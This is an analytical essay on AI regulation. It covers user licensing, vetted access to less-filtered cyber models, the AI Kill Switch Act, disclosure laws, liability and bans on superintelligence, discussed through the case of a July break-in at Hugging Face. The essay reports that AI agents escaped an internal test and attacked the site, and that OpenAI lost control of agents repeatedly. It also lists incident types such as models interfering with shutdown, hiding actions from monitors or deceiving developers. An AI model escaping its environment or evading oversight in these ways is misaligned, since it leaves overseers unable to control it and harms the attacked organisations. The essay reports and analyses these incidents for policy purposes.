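The most literal way to apply this to AI would be to license users. Advocates of an "AI driver's licence" propose that anyone who wants to use an advanced AI system first take an online course on safety and ethics, lasting perhaps five to twelve hours, and pass a test. An international body would set the syllabus, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Companies would have to check that their customers were licensed, and governments would audit the companies and punish violations.

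This could reduce careless use, for instance by teaching an employee not to give an AI agent unrestricted access to a company's accounts. It would do little about malicious use, because a would-be poisoner can pass an ethics test. Background checks would make the licence slower to get, more expensive and less popular, so advocates prefer to leave them out. The select agent programme also requires training, but it does not rely on it to identify dangerous people.

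Another problem is which systems the licence should cover. Advocates suggest those that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. It includes software that sorts job applications, so a recruiter might need a licence while someone with a general-purpose model capable of serious hacking did not. The licence also wouldn't help if the model itself behaved dangerously in the hands of a well-meaning user, as its advocates accept.

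A driving test measures skill at the activity that causes most accidental harm. Nobody has yet shown that a short course could do the same for AI, so even if licensing drivers makes roads safer, licensing AI users may not have a similar effect.

### Filters for everyone, exceptions for the vetted

The companies' programmes start from misuse filters. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate software that screens requests and replies. OpenAI does both, so the model may refuse a request, or the system may block it before the model finishes answering.

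Requests about computer security are difficult to filter because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Suppose a model receives 10 million such requests, of which 100 come from criminals. A filter that catches 99% of the criminal requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 99 criminal requests and about 100,000 honest ones. Vetting eases this problem because the company can loosen the filter for people it has checked and keep it strict for everyone else.

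OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May in which a user asks for working code that exploits a known software weakness. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers help with detecting or fixing the weakness. For a vetted defender, it writes the code but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger checks, would do both.

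OpenAI trained this first cyber model mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The public model therefore already had most of the dangerous ability, with a filter to block its use. Vetting applicants does not protect the public if that filter fails for someone who never applied.

Both companies have since expanded their programmes. The table shows the levels offered in early December 2026 by Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak.

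| Company and level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as analysing malicious software and confirming weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
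| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but normally not on the most capable |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the most capable general models, and access to specialised ones |

The checks become stricter as the access widens. An individual applying to Anthropic needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Even organisations that already have Daybreak Red need separate approval from OpenAI to use its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

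None of this is a licence in the legal sense. Someone Anthropic turns down can lawfully use another company's model, and OpenAI's approval doesn't make an illegal intrusion legal.

### One tester's request

Suppose a hospital hires a tester from a small security firm to find out whether an intruder could reach patients' records through its appointment system. The tester asks one of Anthropic's public models to help demonstrate a break-in, and the filter blocks the request.

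The tester can't get the necessary access alone, because Anthropic offers individuals only the defensive level. An administrator at the firm must apply for Red Team Access. The firm has no recognised testing accreditation, so it must prove that it has been registered for at least a year, show public information about its services, and name at least two testers with suitable certificates. It also sends a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. It then has to attest to its own security, including phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and staff background checks.

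Anthropic aims to decide such cases within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits.

Approval for Red Team Access initially covers only the firm's own systems. Because the hospital is a client, the firm must apply again, which takes about a week. So even if Anthropic meets both targets, the firm waits about three weeks, which is a long time if the hospital suspects that somebody is already inside its network. The firm's staff must also operate the model and review the results themselves, and may give the hospital only the finished work.

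Finally, the administrator adds the tester to a restricted workspace. The blocked request should now go through, although approved users still get some mistaken refusals. In a September letter to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting these errors and said it would keep blocking ransomware development, whatever the user's status. Its rules also forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service, at every level of access.

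Anthropic does not list confirmation from the hospital among its requirements, so it relies largely on the firm's word that the hospital agreed to the test. The select agent programme is stricter because a laboratory needs approval for each transfer of a listed germ. Requiring approval for each security test would close this gap, but it would take many more reviewers and make testers wait longer.

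### Who gets in, and who decides

A criminal who cannot pass the checks might steal or borrow the account of someone who has passed. The companies have done more to prevent theft than borrowing. OpenAI requires individual users to set up two secure login methods, including at least one physical security key. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their software access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them.

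Lending is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates with the borrower. Limiting the number of users and monitoring for unusual activity both help.

Vetting also cannot rule out an insider who passes every check. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. In a 2009 audit, GAO noted that nobody had evaluated whether the staff reliability programmes that followed worked. AI companies raise the same concern, because their employees may have access to models with fewer safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies limit internal access according to need and, potentially, security clearance.

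Monitoring creates a privacy problem. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in its programme, and people may review what the automated system flags. A security tester's records could include unrepaired weaknesses in a client's network that a thief could use. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data on cloud systems they control, but these arrangements do little for independent researchers because they are for organisations.

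Independent researchers face other disadvantages. Some may be very good at finding weaknesses but have no company registration, so they cannot apply for the higher levels at either company. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic said in October that it considers the legal environment where an applicant works, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable security concerns, but they could exclude honest researchers because of where they live.

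Security companies argue that criminals do not face the same restrictions as defenders, according to SecurityBrief US. If attackers already have equally good tools, each week a defender waits for approval helps them, but if they don't, opening the most capable models to everyone would give them better tools. Whether attackers have such tools depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

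Anthropic's compromise is to put Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a finished result, such as a list of suggested fixes. Users never instruct the model directly, so they have much less scope to misuse it and there is less reason to vet each of them. This would suit a hospital that wants to fix its software, but not a researcher who needs to explore an unfamiliar kind of attack.

The companies also act as licensing offices without the duties of a public authority. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but told the users to reapply and did not guarantee that they would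 regain access.

AI companies could adopt the rules on notice and correction that bind American licensing agencies, or a law could require them to. Competition also offers some protection because a tester rejected by one company can try another, although a criminal can do the same.

### Making safeguards compulsory

The companies adopted these filters and checks voluntarily, and could weaken them to win customers. A law could make safeguards a condition of selling a model. For misuse filters, the law would probably need to set a performance standard, such as blocking a set share of dangerous test requests while refusing few legitimate ones. China's rules on forbidden content already set this kind of standard.

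Measuring how well a filter works in ordinary use is harder. Users complain when it blocks honest work, but a harmful request that gets through may go unnoticed. A law would therefore need to require new tests and ongoing monitoring, as well as an examination before release.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a different kind of safeguard. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down. The bill would cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the income test could leave out a new model during its first year on sale, although the Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions annually.

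Companies would have to report serious incidents to the department within 15 days. These would include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend. If the department decided that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

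Shutting down a widely used model could itself do damage, for example if hospitals or banks depend on it. The bill directs the department to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure and to consider lesser measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

The bill followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, but probably would not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. The break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, but it was still in committee in late November. The Senate had blocked a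 similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September.

Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports an objection from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The July attack lends some support to his preference, since it lasted several days, which suggests that OpenAI needed faster detection and response more than another way to turn the agents off. An order under the Kill Switch Act could come even later, because a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident to the department.

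## The case for disclosure and liability instead of licences

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still think licences are the wrong response. They would let companies train and release models without asking permission, but make them publish what they know about the risks and hold them liable for harm. They disagree about why licences would fail, and one of their arguments partly undermines another.

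### Could anyone enforce a licence?

A malicious group can train a model without applying for a licence. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered how a government might catch such a group by watching data centres for very large training runs. But training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so officials would have to watch smaller and smaller runs, and would need other countries to do the same.

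Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to image recognition, where the cost of reaching a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 60 days on 384 chips, or about 550,000 chip-hours. At the lowest cloud price they found, $1.44 per chip-hour, that comes to about $800,000.

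They accepted that a licence only for the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most. The number of years depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and governments lose the ability to police it once it costs $10 million. At the rate Narayanan and Kapoor gave for image recognition, that fall would take more than eight years. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball expected a much faster decline, with a capability becoming about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, the licence would gain about two years.

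A two-year delay could still be useful if defenders used it to repair vulnerable software. A government could also keep raising its threshold, so that the licence covered only the few companies at the frontier and no longer applied to models that had become cheap. The enforcement objection is therefore stronger against a licence meant to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands permanently than against one meant to slow the leading developers.

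In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making society harder to hurt, for instance by fixing software faster or keeping hospitals able to work when their computers fail. Unlike a licence, these measures help no matter who trained the attacker's model. They also take time to put in place, and a licence might be most useful for providing that time.

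### Who would hold the full models?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects to licences even when they work. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on safety would therefore have to deny the public the full model and allow only a restricted service. Company insiders would still have the full version, as would anyone who stole it. Howard feared that these groups could become stronger than any state if AI became powerful enough.

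Howard would rather let many people study and run the most capable models, so that experts outside a handful of companies could find threats and build defences, as they have done in computer security. He would regulate risky uses instead of development. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. He thought that if benchtop DNA printers could make dangerous pathogens, securing them all would be a big job but much less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

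Narayanan and Kapoor add that dependence on a few models creates its own dangers. One security flaw could expose thousands of applications built on the same model, and if the model misjudges a job applicant, every employer that uses it could reject them.

The claim that licences concentrate power is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can enforce them, because a licence that anyone can evade cannot keep powerful models in a few hands. Both claims can be true only if licences stop law-abiding newcomers while criminals and foreign governments ignore them. That is possible, but it is a narrower claim, and it depends on how much licences keep newcomers out. Power can also become concentrated without licences. Without any law making them do so, Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve their least restricted hacking models for selected users.

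A more serious problem with Howard's preference for regulating use is that a model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any customer had access to the agents. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He could reply that a test is a use, but then a law on use would have to cover tests inside the laboratory, and his approach would differ little from regulating developers.

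### Rules that go out of date

Some opponents of licensing still want a great deal of government control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips and keep the most capable models from terrorists, so they differ greatly from Howard on openness. But they prefer presumptive liability to licences because, they argue, AI changes too fast for a licensing system to keep up.

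Under a presumption of liability, a court assumes that the developer is responsible for the harm unless the developer shows otherwise. Like a licence, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only after something has gone wrong. Until then, the developer chooses its own precautions, so no one has to rewrite the rules when developers move from chatbots to agents. The presumption still works only if victims sue and the developer can pay, the two conditions on which Shavell's case for liability depends.

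Ball uses compute thresholds, which several laws and proposals relied on, as an example of how quickly rules can become outdated. Developers found that further training on reasoning problems could greatly improve a model, and some of the resulting models fell below the thresholds although they were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the company and all its models, since a company is likely to last longer than any definition of a model. This is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold but a weaker one against licensing itself, because a licence can also cover a whole company.

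Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It recommends incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a huge increase in staff. But the brief also cautions that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" have no obvious meaning, and that companies will apply them differently unless the government gives clear guidance. A disclosure law needs this guidance nearly as much as a licensing law does, because companies' reports will be hard to compare if they measure different things.

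### Private regulators and a shield from lawsuits

Ball opposes a central regulator, but he is also unhappy with leaving AI to the courts. He worries mainly that developers will be sued over what customers do with their models. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as the telephone. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that when a developer sells human-level intelligence, it is hard to say what the developer could not have foreseen.

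He also expects victims to sue whoever has money. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whether or not it was much to blame. He adds that about 85% of the money in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries reaches victims, a much larger share than in lawsuits.

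His alternative works like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators, after checking their expertise and their independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them, or stay out of the system and take its chances in court.
3. The private regulator sets standards for safety and security, and audits the developer once a year.
4. A certified developer cannot be sued in tort, the law of civil wrongs, when other people misuse its models.
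5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its regulator withdraws the certificate.

Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. Ball tries to prevent this by letting the commission revoke a regulator's licence if its laxity allows a client to cause a major harm. All the regulator's other clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits too, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators. The threat may not be credible, though. If most of the industry had chosen the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose several very large companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might prefer not to act.

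The liability shield also moves costs onto victims. Someone harmed by a certified model could still sue the person who misused it, but hackers are usually hard to find and rarely have much money. The public benefits only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would have, and nobody has tested whether it does. Anthropic and ARI both reject any such protection in their proposals.

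Ball wrote in 2025 that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people on the internet, the developer could and probably should be liable. On that view, he would not have protected OpenAI from liability over Hugging Face.

### What the disclosure laws require

Legislatures have mostly chosen disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European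 Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California's | Any general-purpose model; stricter duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Document the model and summarise its training data; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
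| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

None of these laws requires a licence, because no official has to approve a model before its release. A company in California can publish its report and release the model on the same day. In Europe, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

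New York came closer to a ban on unsafe models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's. Even under the original bill, developers would have judged their own models first, and the state could have sued afterwards if it disagreed.

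The Commission's power under the AI Act to withdraw a model is much like the power to revoke a licence. But a product that needs a licence stays off the market until the regulator approves it, while a model under the Act stays on sale until the Commission has gathered its evidence and made a decision. A recall would also achieve little against an open-weight model already in circulation.

California's law has a different weakness. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The fine is also small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Much of the law's force probably comes from other sources, such as its protection for employees who report dangers and the ability of courts and journalists to use a broken promise against the company.

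The reporting duty has gaps too. Under the California law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in at Hugging Face did neither. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute whether July's events met that description.

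### California sues OpenAI

Courts can act where a disclosure law does not apply. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted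 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

The first page of the complaint cites two general California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. To prove a public nuisance, the state must normally show that OpenAI created or helped create a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the community. That could be difficult because the known victims are particular organisations, while everybody else mostly faces a risk of future harm. California courts have accepted public nuisance claims over products before. Three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, knowing its dangers, paid $305 million in a 2019 settlement after courts found them liable. But Oklahoma's highest court overturned a nuisance verdict over opioid painkillers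 in 2021, partly because it considered nuisance law a poor way to regulate products.

The unfair competition claim looks easier to prove. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive the public, but does not have to find a customer who relied on them. OpenAI had described its monitoring and secure testing environments in some detail, so the court can compare those descriptions with what happened.

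Disclosure and liability can support each other, because a court can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. But the use of published statements in court also gives companies a reason to publish less. The state uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew the danger. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping federal accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. A disclosure law for AI might need similar protection, at least for reports of near misses.

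OpenAI has not accepted the state's account. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is only weeks old, and the court has yet to decide whether the attack was foreseeable, whether OpenAI's promises were misleading, or whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance.

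Bonta is mainly asking the court to change how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. If he wins, a judge could set rules for how the company isolates and monitors its agents. Those rules would resemble licence conditions, but they would bind only one company and come from a judge who may know little about AI. Ball warned in 2025 that the first serious standards might be written this way.

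Other plaintiffs want different things from the courts. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT, on ten counts that include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). That case could help settle whether a developer must pay for harm even when it has been careful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight more state suits, which were filed separately on 14 October but share long identical passages. On 12 November, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI companies (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026), asking for a halt to the development of new models, which would be a much harsher restriction than a licence.

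### Can liability deal with a catastrophe?

Supporters of licensing reply that disclosure and liability come too late for a disaster that is irreversible and too expensive for any company to pay for.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging companies for the risk of a disaster when they cause a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, would cover the part of the risk that no one could pay for afterwards.

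Suppose a company worth $50 billion tests its models in a way that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected liability is only $5 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Now suppose the same practice also causes a small accident about once every ten years. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages each time, the company pays an average of $100 million a year, which equals the expected harm from the disaster, and it can afford each payment.

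The break-in at Hugging Face is roughly the kind of accident Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but similar agents might have attacked something much more important. But a jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, when specialists disagree about the odds by factors of a hundred or more. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, the award in this example would be 100 times that amount.

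Some disasters might also come without any smaller accident first, so the company would never face the damages claim that was supposed to make it careful.

Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to inspect the company beforehand and charge more for dangerous practices. But it also has a reason to leave the market if it cannot estimate the risk. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among many others, struggling to afford cover or find any at all. If the law forbade companies to train frontier models without insurance, an insurer that refused to cover a company would in effect be denying it a licence, without having to give reasons or hear an appeal as a public agency would.

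Insurance coverage is limited as well. American nuclear operators share a pool of roughly $16 billion to pay claims after an accident, less than 2% of the cost of the disaster in the example. They still need a licence to run a reactor.

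## The case for prohibition

A regulator can license a nuclear reactor because engineers know how to run one safely and inspectors can check whether an operator is doing so. Supporters of prohibition say that neither is true of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would outperform people at almost every mental task. They argue that no company could show it was fit to build one, and no examiner would know what evidence to ask for. They want governments to ban superintelligence until somebody solves these problems, and many of them would license less dangerous AI in the meantime.

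In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares developing superintelligent AI with the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne says that leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance, because they see no technical way for people to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

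Other technologies came into use before anyone could prove them safe. People flew long before anyone could certify an aircraft, and investigators learned from the crashes. But people can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still change course. The case for a ban therefore depends on the claim that the first serious failure could be permanent. That claim is much more plausible for an AI system that could overpower a government than for one that could break into a bank.

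A ban that ends once someone proves safety is much like a licence that nobody can yet get. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. His *Statement* (2026) calls for licensing regimes that would make companies guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable. If no company can honestly give that guarantee, the licensing requirement works as a ban. The main practical difference is who can lift the restriction. An agency under pressure could quietly accept weaker evidence, while a ban written into law would stay until legislators voted to change it, even if good evidence of safety had emerged.

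### Germ weapons and machine guns

Governments already use both bans and licences to control germs. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 and now joined by almost every country, forbids members to develop or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A university can study anthrax under the US select agent programme, but neither the university nor the US government may make an anthrax bomb.

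This ban depends on purpose, so it covers germs that nobody has created yet. But purpose is hard to verify, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. No country now openly keeps biological weapons, although the US government believes Russia and North Korea have secret programmes.

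American gun law bans a type of firing mechanism in new civilian guns. A customer can buy an ordinary rifle from a licensed dealer after a background check. Machine guns, which fire more than one shot for each pull of the trigger, have needed federal registration since 1934, and in 1986 Congress closed the registry to new guns for civilians. Civilians can still trade the roughly 176,000 already registered, with federal approval for each transfer. The fixed supply has pushed prices into the tens of thousands of dollars.

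Crimes with registered machine guns are very rare, but the 1986 closure can't be the only reason, because registration had already been compulsory for 52 years. The ban has been less successful against illegal guns. Between 2017 and 2021, federal agents recovered 5,454 conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary gun fire automatically, compared with 814 in the previous five years.

### ControlAI's four bans and three licences

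ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, combined bans with licences for AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. They would enforce four prohibitions, even against models too small to need a licence:

- **Superintelligence:** AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
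- **Unbounded systems:** Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case showing why it won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- **Breakout:** Systems must not be able to escape their designated environment. The regulator could also forbid access to outside networks that it considered unsafe, even if the developer had authorised it.
- **AI improving AI:** AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly those that humans did not write directly.

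A regulator could respond to a violation by withdrawing the developer's licences, deleting its systems or seeking criminal prosecution. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would clearly have violated the rule against breakout.

Work that did not violate these prohibitions could still need one of three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | 10^25 operations in training | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that becomes too dangerous |
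| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres | 10^17 operations per second | Tracking hardware and checking who customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None | Keeping any changes to the model within the safety rules |

The compute licence would apply even to small facilities. A data centre running at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training licence. The low threshold would make it harder for a developer to hide a large training run by splitting it among many data centres. But about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, can reach that speed, so many universities and ordinary businesses could need a licence.

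The application licence could cover even more people. A hospital that built an appointment assistant on a licensed model would need one, although approval would be automatic because the assistant would not make the model significantly more capable. A company that retrained the same model to be better at hacking would face a real review. ControlAI's version for the United States would also make applicants declare their intended purpose and industry, so that a company could not get approval for a harmless use and then sell the model for a riskier one. The American regulator would have commissioners from both main parties, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it.

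### From an open letter to draft laws

In October 2025, the signatories of a short statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The Future of Life Institute, which reproduced the statement in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement did not define superintelligence or explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

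On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the British parliament. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Unlike ControlAI's earlier scheme, the bill does not provide for licences.

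The bill has little chance of becoming law. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not back this one. Ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though supporting rules in general is easier than voting for this bill.

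Two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval, something like a licence, before deploying advanced systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Fortune considered it unlikely to pass Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for greater government oversight.

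Most prohibitionists also want a treaty, because a national ban would not stop other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, but people would keep access to current, safe AI applications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the agreement, says in its *Summary* that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The agreement would therefore focus on hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

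Diplomats have agreed on much less than prohibition. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared at the United Nations in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre notes that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week.

### Would a halt help authoritarian states?

Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but in his November essay he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last point. A halt could also lead to more deaths from disease. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

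Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless insight, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

Prohibitionists could use this argument too. If researchers still have so much to learn from current models, they could learn it before anybody trains stronger ones. But Amodei's point about bacteria might then apply again. A safety method that works on today's models could fail on a far more capable one, and researchers might be unable to tell whether it does without building that model.

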